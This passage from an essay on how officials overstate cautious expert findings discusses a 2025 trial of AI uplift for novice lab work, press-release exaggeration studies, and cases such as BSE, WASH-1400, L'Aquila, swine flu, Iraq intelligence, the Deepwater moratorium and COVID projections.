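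The trial covers only novices, so it does not show whether AI helps trained biologists. The researcher writing for METR stresses that the trial tested a single threat and cannot be the only basis for assessing the risk.

Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design and authorised its publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped to pay for it, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for helping with the design. A minister who wanted to scrap a rule on AI safeguards could say that "leading security experts and the companies themselves stand behind this research". Many listeners would assume that these experts and companies supported scrapping the rule, but advising on how to run a trial does not commit anyone to a policy. The researcher who wrote for METR argues that companies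 should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

### A sentence that keeps the hedges

An accurate one-sentence summary of the trial would be something like this:

An eight-week trial in 2025 compared novices who had the internet and the AI models of the time with novices who had only the internet. Four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without it completed three core laboratory tasks, which is too few to tell whether AI helped. In an unplanned analysis, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

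Each of its hedges blocks a particular misreading:

- "Eight-week", "in 2025" and "of the time" limit the result to a short period and to models that companies have since improved on.
- "Novices" keeps anyone from applying it to trained scientists.
- "And the internet" makes clear that the trial measured what AI adds to ordinary searching. Transformer blurs this by describing the participants as having either an AI model or the internet.
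- The counts show that the groups differed by one person.
- "Three core laboratory tasks" is narrower than "making a virus", and much narrower than carrying out an attack.
- "Too few to tell whether AI helped" stands in for "no significant difference", which is easier to misread.
- "Unplanned" is a reason for extra caution, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing their data may settle on one that happens to look interesting. Hong and colleagues reduce this worry by showing that other versions of their model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.
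- "A typical task" keeps the 1.42 from being applied to the whole sequence.
- The interval shows that the data are compatible with AI being a hindrance, no help at all, or a considerable help.

A minister would need a version short enough for a speech, such as "The trial was too small to show whether 2025 AI models help novices do this kind of laboratory work, but a very large effect is unlikely." This leaves out the numbers but keeps the uncertainty, which is more important if there isn't room for both.

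### Exaggeration in university press releases

Several people may each make some of these changes. A researcher might round a figure, a press officer might shorten the sentence, and a journalist might write the headline. A minister's adviser might then find that headline through Google, as Stevens's colleagues often did. In health research, many overstatements are already there when a university announces the study, so journalists and advisers don't deserve all the blame.

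*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration beyond what the journal article contained: more direct advice, stronger causal claims from correlational findings, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. Each kind appeared in between 33% and 40% of the relevant press releases.

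*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of press releases that were exaggerated, then the share of news stories that were exaggerated when the press release was and when it was not.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases, 2011 | News after exaggerated / other releases, 2011 | Press releases, 2014–15 | News after exaggerated / other releases, 2014–15 |
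|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% / 17% | 51% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% / 18% | 27% | 82% / 16% |
| Humans inferred from animals or cells | 36% | 86% / 10% | 21% | 72% / 9% |

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news held up for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect they defined exaggerated advice poorly. If a study linked chocolate to lower disease risk and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much, they had to count the warning as an exaggeration.

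Sumner and colleagues also report that the odds of an exaggerated causal claim in the news were 20 times higher when the press release had exaggerated. This figure is easy to misreport as "20 times as likely". Causal claims were exaggerated in 81% of news stories when the press release had exaggerated and in 18% when it hadn't, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as likely. The ratio of the odds is larger because odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so 81% is odds of about 4 to 1 and 18% is odds of about 1 to 5.

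These studies are correlational, so they cannot prove that exaggerated press releases cause exaggerated news. Some journal articles may be easy to overstate, so a press officer and a journalist could each exaggerate the same one independently. Sumner and colleagues think press releases are the more likely source because other research shows that journalists rely on them heavily. Their baseline, the journal article, is also imperfect. They undercounted exaggeration if the article itself exaggerates, and a stronger press release could be justified if the article is too cautious.

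Sumner and colleagues hold the scientific authors, rather than press officers, responsible for most of the exaggeration in university press releases, because scientists usually help to draft the releases and approve them before they go out.

Neither study found clear evidence that exaggeration gets more coverage. In 2011, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 9 points lower to 22 points higher. Bratton and colleagues conclude that there "appears to be no benefit" in coverage from exaggerating, which comes close to treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". They also cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news, with an interval from 1.02 to 2.04. The Dutch study also found the strong link between exaggeration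 in press releases and in news. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found broadly the same link for press releases from journals.

The fall in exaggerated animal research, from 36% to 21%, suggests that universities can change their habits. By then, many of them had signed an agreement to be open about their use of animals, including in press releases. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement is the likely reason for the fall, though they did not test this. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a fall in overstated causal claims after the research on health news, but the timing alone does not show that the research was responsible.

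## When have cautious findings been used to declare a risk negligible?

Exaggerated press releases mostly make a finding sound more exciting. Governments have also exaggerated reassuring findings, turning "unlikely" into "safe". Three such cases are unusually well documented because later investigations compared what the experts had said with what officials told the public. A public inquiry did this for British beef, a scientific review for American nuclear reactors, and a criminal trial for an earthquake in the Italian city of L'Aquila.

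### BSE and British beef

In November 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that spread through feed containing animal remains. It resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human illness, which raised the worry that people might catch it from beef. In April 1988 the government asked a working party of four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on the danger to animals and people.

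Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. In the next sentence, it warned that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

The group had no direct evidence on whether people could catch BSE. It relied largely on evidence about scrapie, which British sheep had carried for over 200 years without any sign that it infected humans. Its reassurance therefore depended on BSE behaving like scrapie. It also noted that these diseases take so long to develop in people that complete reassurance might be a decade or more away.

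The warning about consequences mattered as much as the low probability. Southwood's group gave no numbers, but even a 1 in 100 chance of a disease that would kill 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, which is enough to justify some expensive precautions.

Its recommendations were less cautious than its warning. It advised the government to destroy cattle that showed signs of BSE and advised makers of baby food to avoid certain offal. But cattle typically carry BSE for years before they look ill, and the group did not recommend keeping the brains and spinal cords of apparently healthy animals out of food for adults. Lord Phillips, the judge who later led the public inquiry into BSE, criticised the group for not explaining why only babies needed this protection.

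The government acted on several points before it received the report. It had ordered a ban on the suspect feed, effective from 18 July 1988, before the group recommended anything. That August, on the group's early advice, it began slaughtering visibly sick cattle. It was also worried about cost. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry*, Southwood said the agriculture ministry's top official, Sir Derek Andrews, had told him beforehand that he hoped the recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews replied that no record supported this.

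On 16 February 1989, a week after receiving the report and before publishing it, the ministry told Parliament there was "no evidence" that BSE could pass to humans. This was true but not very informative. Vets had identified the disease little more than two years earlier, so even if people were catching it, few would have had time to fall ill.

Ministers published the report on 27 February. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, includes the statement that Baroness Trumpington, a junior agriculture minister, gave to the House of Lords. Her statement reproduces the group's main conclusion accurately but softens the warning from "extremely serious" to "serious". Where it describes the risk in the government's own words, "appears remote" becomes "very remote". It uses "extreme" to describe the government's own precautions, which ministers were taking "as a matter of extreme prudence". The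 agriculture minister, John MacGregor, gave the Commons an almost identical statement, according to Hansard (1989).

These are small changes, and the ministry published the full report on the same day, so anyone could check. But the warning soon disappeared completely. In April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked whether the ministry had assessed the danger from cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill, which Southwood's recommendations did not cover. The entire reply in Hansard was that the Southwood report "concludes that it is most unlikely" that BSE will have any implications for human health.

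In June 1989 the government announced that it would ban the riskiest cattle offal from all human food, which went further than Southwood had recommended. But the government sounded less careful than it was being. Hansard records MacGregor reminding MPs that the working party regarded the risk as remote, and again speaking of "extreme prudence".

In May 1990 vets reported a similar disease in a pet cat. Scrapie was not known to infect cats, so the case was a reason to doubt that BSE would behave like scrapie. The chief medical officer responded that everyone could eat British beef safely, and MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was no conceivable risk of catching BSE from beef.

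The BSE Inquiry, which reported in 2000, summarised ten years of government messages as three claims: there was no evidence that BSE could be transmitted to humans, it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and beef was safe to eat. A reader of Southwood's report in 1989 could have accepted the first two, but the third does not follow from them, because a food that is probably harmless may not yet be known to be safe.

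On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that ten young people had contracted a new variant of CJD, probably from exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days. The new disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The cattle epidemic was also far larger than the ministry had expected. In February 1989, with 2,888 confirmed cases, the ministry had tentatively forecast that the disease would stay at its current level until 1993, but there were more than 36,000 cases in 1992 alone.

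Phillips concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing panic, but Phillips called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. He also criticized the government for never properly explaining the possible danger to the people who had to enforce its precautions. Slaughterhouse workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to be careful about removing spinal cord, and in 1995 inspectors found pieces of it still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

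It is much harder to say whether the reassurance caused any deaths. In 1996 the government's advisers thought the first victims had most likely been infected before the 1989 offal ban. Southwood wrote in *Too secret...too late* that we may never be certain whether lax enforcement after 1989 caused even one death, but he accused the ministry of an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice".

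The record does not show that ministers had settled their policy before consulting Southwood, since they ordered the slaughter of sick cattle on his group's advice. A more alarming report would probably have led them to do more. But they fail the other two of the four tests, because they claimed more than the group had found and kept citing its 1989 judgement after the infected cat had weakened the comparison with scrapie. They did not hide the cat's infection, which was front-page news, but they spoke as if it changed nothing.

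### Reactors and meteorites

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) commissioned a study of how likely serious accidents were at nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The final version appeared in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

No large reactor of the type Rasmussen's team was studying had melted down, so the team could not count past disasters. It broke accidents into chains of smaller failures and estimated the chance of each. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 50, and the surrounding building then leaks one time in 10. The chance of a melted core is 1 in 50,000 per year, and the chance of one with a large release of radioactivity is 1 in 500,000 per year.

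This multiplication works only if each probability is estimated given the failures that came before it. If a single fire can disable several safety systems at once, treating their failures as independent makes the risk look much too small. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker using a candle to find air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. Operators managed to cool the reactor by other means.

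The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. It analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to a hundred plants. It did not estimate the risk of sabotage.

Few people read the main report and its long technical appendices. Most relied on the executive summary, which compared reactors with more familiar dangers. With 100 reactors running, the summary put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for car accidents. It put the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing 100 or more people at 1 in 100,000, the same as for a meteorite strike killing that many.

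These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The study estimated that the worst accident it described would cause 3,300 early deaths, followed by about 1,500 cancer deaths a year. If those continued for thirty years, the comparison with meteorites would leave out 45,000 cancer deaths. The study stated in a note to the graph that the probabilities could be five times higher or lower. Its summary also included a much less reassuring figure, a 1 in 20,000 chance per reactor of a core melt each year. At that rate, a hundred reactors would have about a 1 in 200 chance of at least one core melt each year.

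By 1975 the United States had long been committed to nuclear power. More than 50 reactors were running, and the AEC had promoted the industry as well as regulating it. The AEC wanted a study of the risks for Congress's debate over whether to renew the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the industry must pay after an accident. An earlier study, done for the AEC by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the mid-1960s, had estimated that a worst-case accident might kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC did not publish that study until 1973, when threatened with a lawsuit.

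The AEC released a draft of Rasmussen's study in August 1974, and supporters of nuclear power were soon telling the public that a reactor was no more likely to kill them than a meteorite. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, endorsed the final version. Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in December 1975. It might well have done so without the study, because the industry had relied on the Act since 1957.

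An American Physical Society panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis said in 1975 that the draft seriously underestimated cancer deaths, and Rasmussen's team raised its estimates in the final version. At the urging of Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC then asked Lewis to lead a full review, which he delivered in September 1978.

The Lewis committee praised the method and recommended that regulators use it more. But it found that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its estimates, partly because the data were thin and partly because the team had not adequately accounted for failures that share a cause. The committee could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. An opponent of nuclear power who cited Lewis as proof that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen thought would therefore also have overstated a finding.

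It judged the executive summary more harshly, calling it a poor description of the report and saying that it had "lent itself to misuse" in arguments about reactor risks. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the summary, explicit or implicit, and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and about half its core melted. The accident caused no immediate deaths. It fits badly with the study's estimate but does not refute it. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. The chance of a core melt in that time is about 2% at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per year, and about 11% at the upper end of the study's range, 3 in 10,000 per year.

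The study had correctly identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk at a time when regulators were concentrating on huge pipe breaks. The accident at Three Mile Island made these risks obvious. But the controversy over the study's overstated summary had made the NRC's staff wary of the whole study, including this part.

The policy clearly preceded the research, at least for building reactors. The AEC had already carried on after receiving the unfavourable Brookhaven estimate, which suggests that another unfavourable result would not have stopped the programme. Supporters' claims went beyond the study when they omitted its uncertainty and its estimate of cancer deaths. The evidence that they left out contrary findings is mixed. The AEC kept the Brookhaven work from the public for years but had released it by the time Rasmussen's draft appeared, and the physicists'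 objections were public too.

### The meeting at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009. A local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was frightening people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, sent members of the Major Risks Commission, the government's scientific advisers on disasters, to meet in the city on 31 March.

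The meeting on 31 March lasted about an hour. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, said that a large earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be absolutely ruled out. Another seismologist, Claudio Eva, said that nobody could claim there would be no strong earthquake in such an active area. The experts agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a series of small shocks is not a reliable sign of a big one.

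On 30 March, Bertolaso had already told Daniela Stati, the regional official responsible for civil protection, what they would say. Police recorded the call because they were tapping his phone in an unrelated corruption inquiry, and the newspaper *La Repubblica* published it in January 2012. Bertolaso told Stati that the meeting was "more of a media operation", meant to silence imbeciles and calm people down. He said Italy's leading seismologists would explain that the situation was normal, and that a hundred small shocks were better than silence because they released energy and prevented a harmful one.

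That theory is wrong. An earthquake's energy grows about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude, so it would take around 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. Small shocks also slightly raise the chance of a larger one in the following days.

The public nevertheless heard the theory from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. He told a television reporter that the scientific community had assured him there was no danger, because the shocks were continually discharging energy. The reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, and De Bernardinis agreed, recommending a Montepulciano. He recorded the interview before the meeting, but viewers saw it afterwards and could easily have taken it for the experts' conclusion. He and the commission's vice-chairman, Franco Barberi, also spoke at a press conference after the meeting,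 when most of the other experts had left.

A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3.32 in the morning on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila traditionally slept outdoors after a strong tremor, and two noticeable tremors had occurred earlier that night. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon who lost his wife and daughter, said his family had stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

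Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis, Barberi, Boschi, Eva and three other participants with manslaughter, arguing that they had assessed the risk superficially and given false reassurance, which led some of the victims to stay indoors. Much of the foreign press wrongly reported that the seven were accused of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted everyone except De Bernardinis and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the appeal court's decisions a year later. Another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

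The scientists had a good defence. Their statements at the meeting were accurate, and "unlikely" was a reasonable word for the danger, since most runs of small shocks die away without a large earthquake. One happened six days later, but unlikely events sometimes happen even when the estimate was right. The scientists also had no basis for recommending an evacuation, which would have meant moving tens of thousands of people with no idea when they could return. Seismologists could only repeat what they had told the city for years, that it lay in one of the most dangerous areas in Italy and needed stronger buildings. The department, rather than its advisers, was responsible for telling the public. Nothing in the recorded call suggests that the scientists knew what Bertolaso wanted from the meeting.

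The prosecutors had a point, though, about what the experts failed to do. The experts met in a frightened city full of old, weak buildings, and they did not advise residents on what to do if the ground shook again. They could also have publicly contradicted the claim about discharging energy in the six days after the meeting, if they knew about it. The appeal court did not consider these omissions a crime.

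Of the three cases, L'Aquila has the best evidence that officials chose their message before consulting the experts, because Bertolaso was recorded doing so. It is less clear that they would have kept to that message whatever the experts said. If Boschi had told the meeting that a major earthquake was probable, it is hard to believe that officials would have kept telling residents to relax. But no seismologist could have said that, so Bertolaso ran little risk of an inconvenient answer. The claim that there was "no danger" went beyond anything in the minutes and left out the experts' statement that a strong earthquake was possible.

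### How far the experts' own wording was to blame

In all three cases officials overstated what the experts had found, but not all of them had made up their minds beforehand. British ministers consulted Southwood sincerely and followed most of his advice, then exaggerated his confidence. Bertolaso wanted the experts' authority for a message he had already composed. The case of the reactor study shows that findings can be misused even if no disaster follows, because the comparison with meteorites was misleading in 1974 and would have been just as misleading without the accident at Three Mile Island.

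The experts' own summary did the most harm in the reactor case. In it, Rasmussen's team compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites, left delayed cancers out of the comparison and put the uncertainty in a note. A politician could therefore mislead an audience by quoting the summary accurately. The main report contained the cancer estimates and a wider discussion of uncertainty, but few members of the public would look there.

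Southwood's summary was much better because the warning came immediately after the reassurance, so ministers had to weaken or omit it themselves. But the report still made this easier. It put no number on the "remote" risk, so calling it "very remote" did not contradict any figure. The group was also clearer that the danger was unlikely than that this conclusion rested on a comparison with sheep. And because the group recommended so little protection for adults, a minister could reasonably have assumed that it did not take its own warning very seriously.

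The experts at L'Aquila left their meeting without issuing a written statement, and officials did not finalise the minutes until 6 April, after the earthquake. For six days, residents who wanted to know what the scientists had concluded had to rely on the officials who spoke for the scientists. If the scientists and the department had jointly approved a short text before the meeting ended, journalists could have compared it with De Bernardinis's interview. The text could not have prevented the interview, because he had recorded it before the meeting began.

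## When have cautious findings been used to justify drastic action?

British ministers and Italian officials made the risks from beef and earthquakes sound lower than their experts had judged them. A government that wants to act is tempted to make a risk sound greater. President Gerald Ford set out in 1976 to vaccinate the entire American population, George W. Bush took the country to war in Iraq in 2003, the Interior Department halted deep-water drilling in 2010, and Boris Johnson ordered a second lockdown in England that began in November 2020. In each case, someone presented the specialists' judgement as firmer than it was, sometimes in private and sometimes unintentionally.

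### Thirteen sick recruits

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died after an overnight hike. Most had a common strain called Victoria. But on 12 February the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four recruits, including the one who died, had swine flu.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstruct what happened next from files and interviews. Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, asked the two Harvard professors to write the book because he wanted lessons for his own decisions.

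Specialists had good reasons to worry. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 would have had antibodies against it. Researchers believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. But the new virus seemed to have stayed inside the camp. By March investigators had found 13 men who had been ill with it, and blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had been infected. They looked elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found no other outbreak that had spread between people.

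On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on vaccination met to decide what manufacturers should produce for the next winter. Most of those present later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent flu researcher, thought one very likely. Nobody gave a number at the meeting, because they regarded their estimates as hunches, not science. Few expected the disease to be severe, but no one felt able to promise that it would be mild.

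The private odds come from interviews held after the pandemic failed to appear, so hindsight may have lowered them. They would still have been useful to a president. A repeat of 1918 required both a pandemic and an exceptionally deadly virus. If the chance of a pandemic was 20% and the chance that it would be that deadly was 2%, the chance of both was 0.4%, or 1 in 250. If each chance was 2%, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

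The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it to people. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of injecting it. No one answered, and David Sencer, the CDC director chairing the meeting, did not pursue the question. The day before, Sencer's staff had dismissed stockpiling because a flu shot takes two weeks to work, while infection causes illness within days, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country before clinics could respond. This was a serious argument for vaccinating early if the virus reappeared, but it did not settle what to do if the summer passed without another outbreak.

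### From "possible" to "will"

On 13 March, Sencer finished a nine-page memo addressed to the health secretary, David Mathews, but meant for the president. He proposed immunising 213 million people in three months for $134 million. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, he framed three of the memo's four options to be rejected. He also treated manufacturing the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, due within two weeks because the manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine.

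Mathews met Sencer on 15 March and asked how probable a pandemic was. "Unknown," a senior health official replied. Mathews took this to mean the probability was above zero, which he thought was enough reason to act. He later said that no elected government could tell voters after a disaster that it had done nothing because the risk was only 2% or 5%. On the morning of the meeting, Mathews wrote to the White House budget director in much stronger terms.

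| Date in March 1976 | Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most committee members, privately | A 2–20% chance of a pandemic, probably not a severe one |
| 13 | Sencer, in his memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu, with the death toll of 1918 among the opening facts |
| 15 | Mathews, to the budget director | There "will be" a major epidemic, projected to kill one million Americans |
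| 24 | Ford, to the public | A "very real possibility" that there could be an epidemic, though no one knew how serious |

Mathews apparently got his figure of a million deaths by doubling the 1918 toll, because the population had doubled since then. Sencer had put the 1918 figures near the top of his memo, but he had never written that the new virus would be as deadly as the old one, and Mathews drew that conclusion himself.

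The wording became firmer inside the government and more careful again when Ford spoke to the public, so the firmer claims misled the people making the decision. By the time Ford discussed the memo with his advisers on 22 March, rejecting it was dangerous, because a leak would show that he had ignored a warning. "That memo's a gun to our head," one adviser remembered thinking. Neustadt and Fineberg remark that the memo reads as if Sencer designed it to have this effect, but his colleagues believed he had just made the strongest case he could.

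Ford postponed his decision until he had heard from scientists. On the afternoon of 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none. He then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to raise doubts privately, and nobody came. Shortly afterwards he announced the programme to the press with Salk and Sabin beside him.

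Several of the scientists felt that Ford had used them. Sencer had called one the night before to tell him when to speak, and a fact sheet for journalists arrived while Ford was still consulting. Alexander was not among the guests. One expert who attended later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was certain.

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that Ford wanted to hear the experts' views and that party politics did not drive the programme, although a meeting that ends with a prepared announcement looks like symbolic use. His advisers had warned him that he could not win politically whether or not a pandemic came, and he might well have hesitated if Salk had objected. In their account, health officials and scientists had more fixed ideas than the president. Kilbourne and others on the committee had long wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine,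 and they saw swine flu as an opportunity to do so.

Congress provided the money in April. Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came. On 16 December the government suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis and occasionally kills. The CDC now estimates about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated that year, which would make roughly 400 extra cases.

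The lack of a pandemic does not show that the committee misjudged the odds, because its members had estimated that a pandemic was less likely than not. Neustadt and Fineberg are more critical of officials for committing to injections before they had to, and for never deciding what evidence would make them reconsider.

### Iraq's weapons, with and without "we assess"

The Iraq case concerns intelligence rather than science, but it shows unusually clearly which hedges disappeared. In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on authorising force, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons, an unclassified version of a new National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' joint judgement. After the war the government declassified parts of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared them with the white paper and found striking differences.

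The Senate Intelligence Committee also compared the estimate with the white paper, in a report of July 2004. In one of the committee's examples, quoted in an article archived by Global Policy Forum, the estimate read, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and several nerve agents. The white paper omitted "we assess", along with an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The committee concluded that such cuts had turned assessments into statements of fact and had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

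When the analysts wrote "we assess," readers could tell that they were inferring something they had not observed. The white paper left the phrase out, so its readers could not tell inferences, such as a guess about nerve gas, from observations, such as a photograph of a factory.

The estimate would still have been wrong even if its hedges had been kept. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the senators also found its main judgements on Iraq's weapons to be overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The estimate contained many caveats, but the committee thought the agencies had still not explained the uncertainty properly to policymakers. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

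The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, points to a draft of the white paper from July 2002. Congress did not ask for the estimate until September, so the white paper cannot have begun as a summary of it. The draft does not prove that Bush had already chosen war, because officials could have based it on earlier intelligence. British government minutes of 23 July are better evidence. They record the head of MI6 reporting, after a visit to Washington, that people there now saw military action as inevitable.

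### A sentence that moved in the night

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an enormous oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. President Barack Obama told his interior secretary, Ken Salazar, to recommend safety improvements within 30 days. Salazar's staff wrote 22 recommendations, and seven experts suggested by the National Academy of Engineering reviewed them.

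Salazar published the report on 27 May, while oil was still leaking. In the executive summary he called for an immediate six-month halt to drilling on 33 wells that already had permits. The next paragraph said that seven experts had peer-reviewed "the recommendations contained in this report". Most readers would have taken that to include the halt.

In *Our Views Are Not Appropriately Represented*, the reviewers Arnold, Bea, Baugh and colleagues (2010) wrote that they broadly agreed with the safety recommendations but not with a "blanket moratorium", which officials had added after the final review. The draft they had seen proposed a six-month moratorium on permits for new deep-water exploratory wells, and a pause at the 33 existing wells only long enough to test safety equipment. They accepted both measures. They argued that stopping the existing wells for six months would not measurably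 reduce the risk any further and might hurt the economy more than the spill.

*Drilling Bits of Fiction* (2010), an article circulated as the House Natural Resources Committee's, quotes a letter to politicians in which they complained more bluntly. Salazar was free to recommend what he liked, they wrote, but not "to use our names to justify his political decisions". Several signatories ran oil-industry companies or trained the industry's engineers, which is a reason for caution about their view of the economic cost but has no bearing on whether they had approved the halt.

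The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, traced the change through emails. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) gives the sequence:

- At 11.38 p.m. on 26 May, Salazar's counsellor, Steve Black, sent a draft summary to the White House. The moratorium was on the first page. The sentence about peer review was on the second, straight after a list of the safety recommendations.
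- At 2.13 a.m. the staff of Carol Browner, Obama's adviser on energy and climate, sent back two edited versions. In both they had reordered the text so that the sentence about peer review came directly after the moratorium.
- The department published the summary later that day with the sentence in its new place.

The claim about peer review was accurate in Black's draft. It became misleading when the editors put it next to a different recommendation, although someone who checked it word by word might still have found nothing false.

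The inspector general attributed the false impression to the White House's edit but did not find that anyone had intended it. Every Interior official interviewed denied meaning to suggest that the experts backed the moratorium. Black blamed the rush and said he had read the final version without noticing the problem. Salazar apologised to the reviewers by letter, telephone and in person. Two of them told investigators they accepted that it had been a mistake. A third was inclined to believe so but said he did not know.

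This evidence on intent is incomplete, because the investigators' report describes interviews with Interior officials and reviewers but none with the White House staff who moved the sentence. Kendall (2010), then acting inspector general, added in her covering memo, *Report of Investigation*, that the department had "not definitively violated" the law on the quality of government information, partly because it had apologised and corrected the record. The Republican majority on the House Natural Resources Committee spent more than two years questioning how she had handled the case. Kendall (2012) replied that her office had received no new evidence about the drafting.

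Whatever the editors intended, the experts could not have reviewed the decision. According to Black, his last call with them took place before Salazar proposed the moratorium to Obama. Obama wanted to think about it overnight, so Salazar had Black prepare two summaries, one with the moratorium and one without.

### Four thousand deaths a day

On 31 October 2020 Boris Johnson announced that England would enter a second national lockdown on 5 November. Before he spoke, his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented slides, one of which showed how many people might die each day over the winter according to several academic groups. The highest curve peaked at about 4,000, roughly four times the daily toll at the worst point of the spring. Johnson said that without action deaths could run at "several thousand a day".

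The curves were old scenarios of what might happen if the government imposed no further restrictions. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020), the Labour peer Lord Rooker complained that, according to the small print, the information dated from early October. England had since introduced a new system of local restrictions.

The highest curve was already out of date. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine, and other critics pointed out that it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November. The actual figure for England and Wales in the last week of October was about 200 a day, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020). Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted there, objected that the old projections had "muddied the waters", but he still thought the situation was serious.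 In September Whitty had drawn criticism for warning of 200 deaths a day by mid-November, and the country had reached that number two weeks early.

Another slide from the same press conference mistakenly projected up to 1,500 deaths a day by early December. Vallance had described shorter-term projections like this one as more certain. The government later cut the upper figure to just under 1,000, according to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*.

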